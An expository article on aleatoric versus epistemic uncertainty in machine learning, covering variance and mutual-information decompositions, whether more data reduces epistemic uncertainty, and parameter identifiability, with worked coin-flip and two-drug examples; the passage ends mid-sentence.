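# Whether More Data Removes Epistemic Uncertainty: Identifiability and Predictive Variability in Machine Learning

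## Two kinds of uncertainty and how they are computed

A machine-learning system's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The outcome may be partly random, so that even someone who fully understood the process behind it could not predict it with certainty. This is called *aleatoric uncertainty*, from the Latin word for a die. The system's model of the process may also be incomplete, which causes *epistemic uncertainty*, from the Greek word for knowledge. The distinction helps people decide how to respond. If a diagnostic model's prediction for a patient is uncertain because its training data included few similar patients, the hospital can gather more records or refer the case to a specialist. If the recorded symptoms fit two diseases equally well, more records of the same symptoms will not help.

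The survey *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may assign even odds to whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", just as they may for the outcome of a coin toss. A dictionary would remove their uncertainty about the word but not about the toss.

### From a prior to a prediction

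A *model* is a family of candidate descriptions of how outcomes arise, and its *parameters* are the numbers that pick out one member of the family. In a model of a coin with unknown bias, every flip lands heads with the same probability θ, independently of the other flips, and θ is the only parameter. A neural network is also a model. It takes an input x, such as an image, and its parameters are its weights w, which may number in the millions or more.

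The *likelihood* of a parameter value is the probability that value gives to the observed data. Suppose ten coin flips produce five heads and five tails in a particular order. If θ is the probability of heads, its likelihood is θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵. A fair coin produces that sequence about once in 1,000 attempts, and a coin with θ = 0.9 about once in 169,000, so the likelihood of θ = 0.5 is about 165 times that of θ = 0.9.

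To get probabilities for θ from likelihoods, one also needs a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what one believes about θ before seeing any data. A uniform prior spreads belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each θ and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the probability distribution over the model's unknowns after taking the data into account. The narrower the posterior, the smaller the range of θ values that remain plausible.

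Predicting the next flip requires averaging the probability of heads over all values of θ, weighted by the posterior. This average is the *predictive distribution*. With a uniform prior and h heads in n flips, it assigns heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2).

Averaging predictions over the posterior hides how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a person who knows nothing about the coin, and so holds a uniform belief about θ, predicts heads with probability 1/2, as does a person who is certain that the coin is fair. The first person's uncertainty is partly epistemic, while the second's is entirely aleatoric. To tell the two cases apart, one has to look at the spread of the posterior.

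### Splitting the variance

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived two ways of doing this for neural networks. One uses the variance, which is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Write y for the outcome and f_w(x) for the average outcome that the model predicts at input x when its weights are w. Then

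total variance = E[Var(y | w, x)] + Var(f_w(x))

where the average E and the last variance both run over the posterior. To get the aleatoric term, E[Var(y | w, x)], take each setting of the weights in turn, work out how variable the outcome would be if that setting were the true one, and average the results. To get the epistemic term, Var(f_w(x)), ignore the randomness of the outcome and see how far the prediction itself moves as the weights range over the posterior. A shorter name for this epistemic term is *predictive variability*. The equation is the law of total variance, a standard identity of probability theory, and it holds exactly for any posterior.

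For the coin, count heads as 1 and tails as 0. A flip of a coin with bias θ has variance θ(1 − θ) and mean θ, so the decomposition becomes E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ), the form that Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, use for any yes/no outcome. Under a uniform prior θ has an average of 1/2 and θ² an average of 1/3. The aleatoric part is therefore 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the epistemic part is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The same calculation after some flips gives:

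| Data | Probability of heads | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 5 heads in 10 flips | 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.019 | 0.25 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 flips | 0.5 | 0.24975 | 0.00025 | 0.25 |

The total uncertainty stays the same. After a thousand flips, the observer is exactly as unsure about the next flip as before the first one, but for a different reason.

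The total stays constant in this example because exactly half the flips came up heads. For a yes/no outcome the total variance is m(1 − m), where m is the predicted probability, and here m stayed at 1/2. Seven heads in ten would have moved the prediction to 2/3 and the total to 0.222, of which 0.205 is aleatoric and 0.017 epistemic. The epistemic part, however, goes to zero for any sequence of flips. With a uniform prior it equals m(1 − m)/(n + 3) after n flips, and since m(1 − m) cannot exceed 1/4, it is at most 1/(4(n + 3)).

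The aleatoric column gives the average variance over every value of θ the observer still considers possible, which can differ from the variance of the actual coin. A fair coin has a variance of 0.25 on every flip and a coin with θ = 0.9 has a variance of 0.09, yet before any flips the calculation returns 0.167 for both. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make this point about the entropy version of the split: the aleatoric term is the learner's current best guess, and it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. They also trained image classifiers on growing shares of two standard data sets, from 1% of the examples to all of them. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise toward a fixed value, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. Because the two parts must add up to the total, an error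 in one can easily be an error in both when there is little data.

### Entropy and mutual information

The other decomposition replaces variance with *entropy*, a measure of how hard an outcome is to predict. To compute it, take the probability p of each possible outcome, multiply it by the logarithm of p, add up the products and reverse the sign:

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a flip of a coin with θ = 0.9 about 0.47 bits, and a flip of a two-headed coin none at all. For outcomes on a continuous scale an integral takes the place of the sum. The split is

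H(y | x) = E[H(y | w, x)] + I(y; w | x)

The entropy of the predictive distribution is the sum of an aleatoric term and an epistemic term. The aleatoric term is the expected conditional entropy, which is the entropy the outcome would have if the weights were known, averaged over the posterior. The epistemic term is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the weights, which is how much learning the weights would be expected to reduce the outcome's entropy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes this as the most widely used decomposition.

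For the coin with a uniform prior, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits are aleatoric and 0.28 bits are mutual information. The mutual information falls to about 0.06 bits after five heads in ten flips, and to about 0.0007 bits after 500 heads in 1,000 flips. The table shows the same pattern in different units.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the outcome would provide as much information about the weights as the weights would about the outcome. This makes the term useful for deciding what data to collect next. Depeweg and colleagues tested this use on an artificial problem in which the noise varied with the input. They drew 750 training inputs from three clusters, with few examples in the gaps between them. The epistemic term rose in the gaps, as it should, but total entropy did not distinguish them because the varying noise obscured the epistemic part. The researchers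 then added new examples over 150 rounds, using either mutual information or total entropy to choose them. Mutual information led to better predictions on fresh data (an average log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92, where higher is better). The two strategies performed about equally well on a problem where epistemic and total uncertainty varied across inputs in much the same way.

### What the two measures reward

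*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) derives the two measures, variance and entropy, from different penalties for being wrong. If a forecaster must name a single number and the penalty is the squared error, the lowest expected penalty is the variance. If the forecaster must state probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the lowest expected penalty is the entropy. Sale and colleagues read the epistemic terms in the same way, as the expected reduction in penalty from learning the true parameter before predicting. Before any flips, the best guess for the coin has an expected squared error of 0.25. Knowing θ first would lower the average to 0.167, and the difference is the 0.083 in the table.

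This reading also helps with an objection from Wimmer and colleagues. They compare the uniform prior with the belief that a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, at even odds. Someone with the second belief surely knows more about the coin, yet the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible, against 0.28 for the uniform prior. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Predictive variability has the same property, at 0.25 for the trick coin against 0.083 for the uniform prior. Neither measure is a general gauge of how little someone knows, but both correctly measure how much better one could predict after learning the truth. Learning θ removes all doubt about the next flip of the trick coin, but only some of the doubt under the uniform prior.

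For a yes/no outcome, the two epistemic terms reach zero together because the mean determines the whole distribution. With more than two possible outcomes, predictive variability can be zero while mutual information is positive. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable. Under one the outcome is always 0, and under the other it is −1 or +1 with equal chance. Both have a mean of 0, so predictive variability is zero. The mutual information is 1 bit, since a single observation would reveal which hypothesis is true. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives this sensitivity to the full shape of the distribution as a reason to use entropy alongside variance. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that, as a rule of thumb, the two measures roughly match when each hypothesis predicts a bell curve of about the same width, and diverge when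 the predictions have several peaks, heavy tails or very uneven noise. A claim that epistemic uncertainty is zero or has shrunk is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

### Approximating the posterior of a neural network

The posterior for the coin is a short formula, but nobody can write down the posterior for a neural network. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights rather than a posterior, and the output probabilities from that setting reflect only aleatoric uncertainty. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior with a limited number of weight settings.

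Sampling methods draw settings with frequencies that match the posterior. Depeweg and colleagues call one of them, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the gold standard, though it requires a lot of computation for large networks. An ensemble consists of copies of the network trained separately from different random starts. Wimmer and colleagues put the usual number at five to ten, because each copy requires a full training run. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a single network. If it stays on at prediction time, repeated passes over the same input give different answers that serve as approximate draws. All these methods compute a prediction for each setting and replace the posterior averages in the formulas with averages over those settings. The spread among an ensemble's members, or *ensemble disagreement*, is therefore an estimate of predictive variability and can be a poor one.

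### Does the coin generalize?

The coin fits the usual account of epistemic uncertainty. More flips drive the epistemic part to zero by either measure, whatever the outcomes of the flips. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty by this property. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives the field's definition as the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data.

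But the coin is an easy case because its model is correct by assumption, different values of θ produce heads at different rates, and every past flip is directly informative about the next one. A neural network may have none of these properties. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, notes that the usual view implicitly assumes that data can distinguish one setting of the parameters from another, which is typically not possible in large networks. The coin example therefore leaves open whether its behaviour generalizes and, if so, to which models and which of their predictions.

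## What it means for uncertainty to be reducible with more data

Whether other models behave like the coin depends on what "reducible" and "more data" mean, and people have used both expressions in several ways.

### How reducibility became the definition

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to two views of probability from the period between Pascal and Laplace. Probability was the stable frequency of an event on the aleatoric view and a degree of belief on the epistemic view. Risk analysts later applied the words to uncertainty in models. Hora (1996) thought that epistemic uncertainty could be reduced by expert opinion, additional variables and a better choice of model, as well as by more data. A National Academies Press volume records a similarly broad definition from SSHAC, a committee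 on earthquake hazards, in which epistemic uncertainty may fall as people collect more data and complete more research.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. The distinction therefore depends on the modeler, and the same uncertainty can be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. They keep the two categories because they consider them useful in practice.

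Machine learning researchers narrowed the idea of epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, described it as uncertainty about the model "which can be explained away given enough data", and supported this description with experiments. They trained a network to estimate distances in photographs on a quarter, half and then all of a set of 400 training images, using dropout to approximate the posterior. The average epistemic variance on test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. In a network that labelled objects in road scenes, the epistemic variance of the class scores fell from 0.00196 to 0.00136.

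Kendall and Gal made an exception for inputs unlike the training data, and their results on such inputs were mixed. The road-scene networks' epistemic variance was several times higher on pictures of indoor rooms than on road scenes, and it rose slightly, from 10.9 to 11.8 thousandths, when the networks were trained on more road scenes. The distance networks' epistemic variance on indoor pictures fell from 15.0 to 4.87 with more training data.

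Gruber and colleagues attribute the narrower view to the flexibility of deep networks. If a network can represent almost any function, researchers may assume that the true one is among its candidates. Only the parameter values are then unknown, and training data should settle those. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define "reducible" more carefully. They hold fixed the inputs, the possible outcomes, the candidate models and the process generating the data, and let only the number of examples grow. Others don't define the term. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* cites papers that write "epistemic (reducible)" as though the words were synonyms, and a widely used estimator whose formula automatically makes epistemic uncertainty shrink with more data.

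Current engineering guidance repeats the view in both its broad and narrow forms. *Epistemic uncertainty*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, says that a trained model's epistemic uncertainty will decrease as the training data grow, and that the model's architecture may also affect it. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, allows for reducing it through "more data, observations, or information". PNNL, a United States national laboratory, describes a consensus among risk analysts that further research can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, though it concedes that analysts often find a given uncertainty hard to classify. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) discusses structures under random loads. The wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from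 historical records, and the paper observes that more records give them a better understanding of the load. The wind's statistics correspond to the coin's θ, and each record corresponds to a flip.

### Four meanings of "more data"

Suppose a hospital's model cannot determine which of two diseases a patient has. The hospital could collect more records of the same kind from the same population, add a measurement to every record, or seek out kinds of patients missing from its records. It could also use information that is not a data set, such as a specialist's knowledge of how the diseases develop. The term "more data" can cover all four, but they affect uncertainty differently.

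More records from the same population are like more coin flips. They improve the estimate of how often each disease occurs among patients with given symptoms. If the two diseases are equally common among those patients, the estimate approaches one half and the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

Adding a measurement changes what counts as aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when plotted by one feature and separate completely when plotted by two. Suppose a blood marker is always high in one disease and always low in the other, but nobody yet knows which disease has the high values. Before the hospital measures the marker, a perfect model of the symptoms would still leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis, all of it aleatoric. Once the marker is in the records, there are two hypotheses about which disease a high value indicates. Under either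 hypothesis the diagnosis is certain, so the aleatoric term is zero, and if the two are equally plausible the mutual-information term is 1 bit. The total has not changed, but the uncertainty is now epistemic, and one patient with a confirmed diagnosis would remove it. Realistic cases need more data, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit.

A new feature need not make every individual case more predictable. Gruber and colleagues split the variance of an outcome y at input x according to an unrecorded feature z:

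Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, z)] + Var(E[y | x, z])

The first term on the right is the average variance that would remain after recording z, and the second is the average reduction from recording it. Suppose 27.5% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a test would divide them into two equal groups with rates of 5% and 50%. The variance is 0.199 without the test and averages 0.149 with it. The variance falls to 0.048 in the low-risk group but rises to 0.25 in the high-risk group, where the original model had understated the uncertainty.

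Examples from a different source matter when the original source lacks the relevant information. If the hospital's records cover only adults, more of them may reveal little about how the diseases present in children, even though a few children's records could reveal a lot. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which ways of collecting data are permitted, which *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* calls the acquisition class.

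Other kinds of information can reduce uncertainty without new examples. Assumptions about the form of the answer, for instance, can replace data if they are correct. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's illustrations, a learner has to find a rectangle that separates positive points from negative ones. If the rectangle's sides are known to be parallel to the axes, the existing points determine the labels of two of three new points. If the rectangle may be tilted, none of the three labels is certain.

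In this broadest sense, the claim that epistemic uncertainty is reducible is hard to dispute, but it is also weak. Uncertainty that comes from not knowing a process would disappear if somebody explained the process in full. The claim in the AWS guidance, that a larger training set drawn from the same source will remove the uncertainty, does need an argument.

### Why more of the same data should work

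The argument starts from the assumption that examples arise independently from one fixed process, which may not hold. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that past tosses of a coin are a poor guide to future tosses if somebody may swap the coin.

Now suppose that the true process is among the model's candidates. As data accumulate, each wrong candidate explains them less and less well by comparison. With five heads in ten flips, θ = 0.5 had about 165 times the likelihood of θ = 0.9. With fifty heads in a hundred the ratio is 165 to the tenth power, or about 10²². The logarithm of this ratio grows on average by the same amount with every observation. That amount is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the truth and the candidate:

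KL = Σ p_true(y) log [p_true(y) / p_θ(y)]

For a fair coin, the divergence per flip is 0.51 for the candidate θ = 0.9, using natural logarithms, but only 0.0002 for θ = 0.51. A thousand evenly split flips favour 0.5 over 0.51 by only 1.2 to 1, while 100,000 evenly split flips favour it by about 500 million to 1. The divergence is positive whenever the candidate and the truth assign different probabilities to the data, so enough data will outweigh any initial preference for a particular wrong candidate.

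However, there may be infinitely many wrong candidates, some of them arbitrarily close to the truth. *Posterior consistency* means that, even so, the probability the posterior gives to any region surrounding the true value approaches 1 as data accumulate. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this happens under mild technical conditions if different parameter values imply different distributions of data, except possibly for a set of true values to which the prior gives zero probability. This may reassure an observer whose prior is reasonable for the problem, but it does not guarantee consistency for any particular true value.

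In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz gave conditions under which the posterior concentrates around a particular truth as data accumulate. The prior must give positive probability to the set of candidates within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. Statistical tests must also be able to distinguish the truth from everything outside a surrounding region, with error rates that go to zero as the sample grows. A prior that rules out every heads probability θ above 0.4 fails the first condition for a fair coin, and no number of flips will bring its posterior to 0.5. The conditions matter most for models with infinitely many parameters, where David Freedman showed in the 1960s that a prior can give some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth and still lead to the wrong answer.

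Consistency does not say how fast the posterior narrows. For that, statisticians look at the shape of the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the likelihood plotted against the parameter. A sharp peak means that values slightly away from the best one fit the data much worse, and a flat top means that they fit almost equally well. *Fisher information* is the average curvature that one observation contributes at the true value:

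I(θ) = −E[d² log p(y | θ) / dθ²]

For a coin, this is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 11 for a coin with θ = 0.9. A flip of the biased coin therefore determines θ more precisely. If the curvature is zero in some direction, the likelihood does not constrain the parameters in that direction to second order.

The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* connects this curvature to the posterior. Take a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, where the model is correct, the parameters are identifiable (meaning that unlimited data from the source would determine them uniquely), the Fisher information is positive, and the prior is continuous and positive around the truth. With n observations, the posterior then approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

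1 / √(n I(θ))

centred on an estimate that itself converges to the true value. The width shrinks as one over the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data. For 1,000 flips of a fair coin the formula gives 0.0158, and the exact posterior after 500 heads has the same width to three significant figures. After five heads in ten flips the formula gives 0.158 and the exact answer is 0.139, so the approximation is already tolerable.

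Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so predictive variability falls in proportion to 1/n. The mutual-information term also falls in proportion to 1/n. For a one-parameter model and a new observation from the same source, this term is about 0.72/n bits, which gives the 0.0007 bits for the coin after 1,000 flips.

With several parameters, uncertainty shrinks at the same rate for every prediction, but its amount differs between predictions. If we fit a straight line to n points whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, with noise of variance σ², the predictive variability at input x is approximately σ²(1 + x²)/n. With 100 points, it is 1% of the noise variance at the centre of the data and 101% at x = 10. A prediction there needs about a hundred times as many points as one at the centre for the same precision. More points help at x = 10 only because the model assumes that the line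 continues that far.

The variance that Kendall and Gal measured falls more slowly than 1/n. Quadrupling the data should have divided it by 4, but the variance fell by a factor of only 2.8 for distances and 1.4 for road scenes. This does not refute the theorem, which assumes a fixed model, plenty of data and an exact posterior. Their networks were large, the training sets had only a few hundred images, and dropout only roughly approximates the posterior. The experiment is evidence that one estimate of epistemic uncertainty decreases over a fourfold range of data, but much weaker evidence that the uncertainty eventually disappears.

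The argument that it does disappear therefore needs four premises, in addition to independent examples from a stable source:

1. The model is correct, and the prior gives weight to candidates near the truth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the usual claim about unlimited data assumes this implicitly. A model that fails the condition can become confident in a wrong answer.
2. The parameters are identifiable. If two settings imply the same distribution of data, the odds between them stay where the prior put them.
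3. The data bear on the query, the input at which someone wants a prediction. Learning everything about adult patients is not enough if the model treats children as unrelated.
4. The computed posterior is close to the exact one. The theorems describe exact Bayesian updating, and dropout or a small ensemble may behave differently.

### Reducibility as an expected fall in loss

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* starts from a decision instead of a posterior. Someone must choose an action a without knowing some quantity z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) gives the cost of each combination. The uncertainty is the lowest loss the person can expect, given their current beliefs:

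h = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

As explained earlier, squared error leads to variance as the measure of uncertainty, and logarithmic loss leads to entropy. A decision with a different loss function calls for a different measure. For example, variance and entropy may not suit a hospital that considers a missed disease far worse than a false alarm.

The reduction from new data is h before the data minus h afterwards, and it can be negative. Suppose an observer starts with a uniform prior and sees nine heads in nine flips. The observer now expects mostly heads. If the tenth flip is a tail, the total variance of the next flip rises from 0.083 to 0.139, and predictive variability rises from 0.007 to 0.011. So more data can leave someone less certain, and a claim that uncertainty is reducible has to be about an average or a long run.

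To take an average, one must specify how the data will arise. The paper calls this the data-acquisition policy, and defines the *expected uncertainty reduction* as the average fall in h over the data that the policy would actually produce. With unlimited data this gives

reducible uncertainty = h now − E[h after unlimited data]

and the second term is the irreducible part. The definition requires a loss function, a policy and a method for turning data into predictions. The method need not be Bayesian or have uncertain parameters, so the definition also covers ordinary neural networks.

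Applied to a coin before any flips, with a uniform prior and squared error, the definition gives different answers for different coins:

| Actual coin | Uncertainty now | After unlimited flips | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| θ = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Two-headed | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average over the uniform prior | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The usual epistemic term, 0.083, appears only in the last row. It is the reduction the observer expects, averaged over the coins they consider possible. For a fair coin the actual reduction is zero, so the epistemic term can shrink without predictions improving.

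*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* tested how accurate such forecasts are when the true process is among the candidates and exact updating is possible. It used coin flips and normally distributed numbers, with 1 to 1,000 observations and 50 repetitions. With little data, mutual information was often a poor estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy, but it improved with more data. It was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. These are very simple models, and the paper does not claim that the comparison would give the same result in every setting.

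The definition need not depend on the policy if the model is correct, updating is exact and the policy samples densely across the whole input space, because the final predictions should not then depend on which inputs it chose. Any error in the model or the updating makes them depend on those choices again. In practice nobody has unlimited data or knows the true process, so users must simulate future data with the current model, and the errors are likely to grow as they simulate more data. The paper therefore recommends estimating the benefit of a specific, finite batch of data and giving less attention to splitting uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts.

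Its main criticism of the usual dichotomy is that two words cover too many quantities. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the entropy of the model's predictions after unlimited data, and the model's current estimate of that entropy. For a fair coin, the first three are all 1 bit, but the current estimate before any flips is 0.72 bits. The first three can also differ from one another if the training and evaluation data come from different hospitals, or if the model is wrong. "Epistemic" can mean the entropy of the parameters, the mutual-information term, or the actual fall in predictive entropy after unlimited data.

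Defenders could reply that a term and its estimate often share a name, and that several of these quantities converge when the four premises hold. This reply fits the coin, but the objection is stronger for neural networks, where the premises may not hold and an estimate may converge to something other than its target.

### Separating the source from the remedy

Other critics argue that the dichotomy confuses where an uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can remove it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* reports that Baan and colleagues made this point in a 2023 survey, treating source and reducibility as independent. Ordinary examples support them. Random errors in a cheap thermometer are noise in the data, but a better thermometer would reduce them. Uncertainty about an unrecorded event in the distant past comes from a lack of knowledge, but it may be impossible to remove.

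Gruber and colleagues add that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what counts as knowledge. A die roll is random to someone who records only the results, but someone who measured the die's starting position and every movement could in principle predict it. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the recorded inputs, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. They also dispute Hüllermeier and Waegeman's suggestion that one can safely ignore uncertainty about the choice of model when the model is as flexible as a neural network, since a flexible model still cannot recover unrecorded features or correct badly measured ones.

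The definition of epistemic uncertainty also affects whether information reduces it. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., ICLR Blogposts 2025) contrasts definitions based on disagreement between parameter values with definitions based on how many models remain plausible. Suppose an observer with a uniform prior learns that the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, at even odds. Epistemic uncertainty falls by the second definition because fewer models remain plausible, but rises by the first because mutual information increases, as the earlier comparison of those two beliefs showed.

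Defenders of the dichotomy have a good answer to the die example, because a category can depend on the model and still be useful. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen never claimed that the categories were absolute, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that they make sense only within a given setting. Once the modeler has fixed the recorded features and the candidate models, it is clear whether the roll is random. Accounting has a similar category in "fixed cost", which is useful even though every cost varies over a long enough period.

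They can also say that "reducible" only meant reducible in principle, by some kind of data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* replies that this gives up the usual definition, because reducibility then depends on which data people may collect. It also leaves common practices without support. Engineers who collect more samples for uncertain inputs, or who test an uncertainty estimate by checking whether it shrinks as the training set grows, rely on the narrower claim that more data from the same source reduces epistemic uncertainty. The reply succeeds against those practices but not against the broad definitions of Hora and SSHAC, which never required the reduction to come from a larger training set.

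The most practical defence of the distinction is that it helps people choose data. Gruber and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who found that labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing examples at random or by entropy. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* likewise finds that mutual information guides labelling better than total predictive entropy, even when mutual information is the worse estimate of the long-run gain. It suggests that this is because labelling decisions are short-term, and mutual information tracks what the next few examples will reveal about the parameters. A selection rule only has to rank the available examples well, so it can succeed even if epistemic uncertainty never reaches zero.

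## Identifiability of parameters, functions and predictions

The argument that epistemic uncertainty disappears assumes that data can tell a model's parameter values apart. To see how this can fail, suppose that every patient in a study takes two drugs together, always at equal doses. Each unit of the first drug lowers blood pressure by a, and each unit of the second lowers it by b. At a dose x of each drug, the fall in blood pressure is

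y = (a + b)x + noise

If a + b is 2, the data look the same whether a and b are 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1 (in which case the second drug raises blood pressure). Data from more patients of the same kind improve the estimate of a + b but cannot determine how much each drug contributes.

### Which quantities the data can determine

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two parameter values *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same probability distribution for the data. A model is identifiable if no two different values are equivalent. Writing P_θ for the distribution of data that θ implies, this means

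P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ only if θ₁ = θ₂

More generally, a quantity computed from the parameters is identifiable if it has the same value at all equivalent settings. In the two-drug example, a + b is identifiable but a alone is not.

A prediction is also a quantity computed from the parameters. The expected fall in blood pressure for someone on both drugs, (a + b)x, is identifiable, but the expected fall for someone on the first drug alone, ax, is not. A neural network's whole function can likewise be identifiable even if its weights are not.

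The definition compares distributions rather than data sets, so it does not involve sample size. Identifiability does depend on the source of the data. If some patients in the study took only the first drug, their results would differ depending on whether a was 1 or 2, and both a and b would become identifiable. A claim that a parameter is identifiable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which inputs the source provides.

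### What remains uncertain after unlimited data

Suppose an observer's prior for a and b is a pair of independent normal distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum a + b and the difference a − b then each have variance 2, and they are independent of each other. The data only provide information about the sum. If each of n patients takes one unit of both drugs and the noise has variance 1, the posterior variance of a + b is 2/(1 + 2n), and the variance of a − b stays at 2. Because a is half of the sum plus half of the difference, its variance is a quarter of the two variances added together:

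| Patients | Variance of a + b | Variance of a − b | Variance of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.524 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.50025 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

As data accumulate, the predictive variability for a patient on both drugs, which is x² times the variance of a + b, goes to zero. For a patient on the first drug alone, it is x² times the variance of a, which never falls below x²/2. The mutual-information term for one unit of the first drug alone also stays above zero, falling from 0.5 bits and levelling off at 0.29 bits.

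So not knowing a − b is harmless if doctors always prescribe the drugs together, but it matters if a doctor wants to stop the second drug. Once a + b is known, a million more patients on both drugs would leave the variance of a at 0.5, while ten patients who take one unit of the first drug alone would reduce it to 0.083.

### Ways of being unidentifiable

A parameter value is *locally* identifiable if no other value close to it is equivalent, and *globally* identifiable if no other value anywhere is. In the two-drug example, the pair (a, b) is not locally identifiable, because raising a slightly and lowering b by the same amount does not change the distribution of the data. The Fisher information is zero in that direction.

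Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, discusses a model that is locally identifiable almost everywhere but not globally identifiable. Researchers use two imperfect diagnostic tests to estimate how common a condition is. Each test has an unknown sensitivity (the chance of a positive result in someone with the condition) and an unknown specificity (the chance of a negative result in someone without it). The researchers apply both tests to people from two populations with different rates of the condition.

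Suppose 30% of one population has the condition, and a test has sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.75. The test will be positive for 41.5% of people. The same percentage will test positive if 70% have the condition and the test has sensitivity 0.25 and specificity 0.2. The second description swaps the people who have the condition with those who don't. Applying this swap to both tests and both populations leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the posterior can have two peaks that remain separate however much data researchers collect. They can rule out one peak by assuming that the tests do better than chance.

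This example also shows that identifiability depends on the source of the data. With only one population, the results of two tests provide three independent frequencies, which are too few to determine the five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the rate of the condition). With two populations there are six frequencies and six unknowns, and the model becomes identifiable apart from the swap. But if the condition is equally common in both populations, the second one does not make the model identifiable. If it did, as Gustafson points out, researchers could gain identifiability by splitting a single population at random.

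However, counting unknowns does not reliably show whether parameters are identifiable. In a comment published with Gustafson's paper, Wesley Johnson and Timothy Hanson consider tests that tend to make the same mistakes. With three populations, there are nine frequencies for nine unknowns, yet infinitely many solutions fit.

Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, call a parameter *structurally* identifiable if ideal, noise-free observations would determine it, and *practically* identifiable if the finite, noisy data available determine it reliably. In the drug study, a is structurally unidentifiable. If the two doses instead differed by 2%, with the first drug's dose larger in half of the patients, both a and b would be structurally identifiable, but the data would contain very little information about a − b. A thousand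 patients would reduce the variance of a − b only from 2 to 1.67, and it would take a million to reduce it to 0.01.

Gustafson's two tests have the same problem when the two populations are similar. He calculated the typical error in the estimated rate of the condition for 2,000 people and an average rate of 30%. The error is about 12 percentage points when the populations' rates differ by 10 points, roughly twice the error when they differ by 20. This problem is practical rather than structural, so more data from the same source would eventually solve it, but a study may end long before then.

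### What Bayesian updating does to an unidentifiable parameter

Bayes' rule still gives a posterior when a parameter is unidentifiable. To show what happens, Gustafson rewrites the parameters as an identifiable part φ_I, which alone determines the distribution of the data, and a remaining part φ_N. The posterior then satisfies

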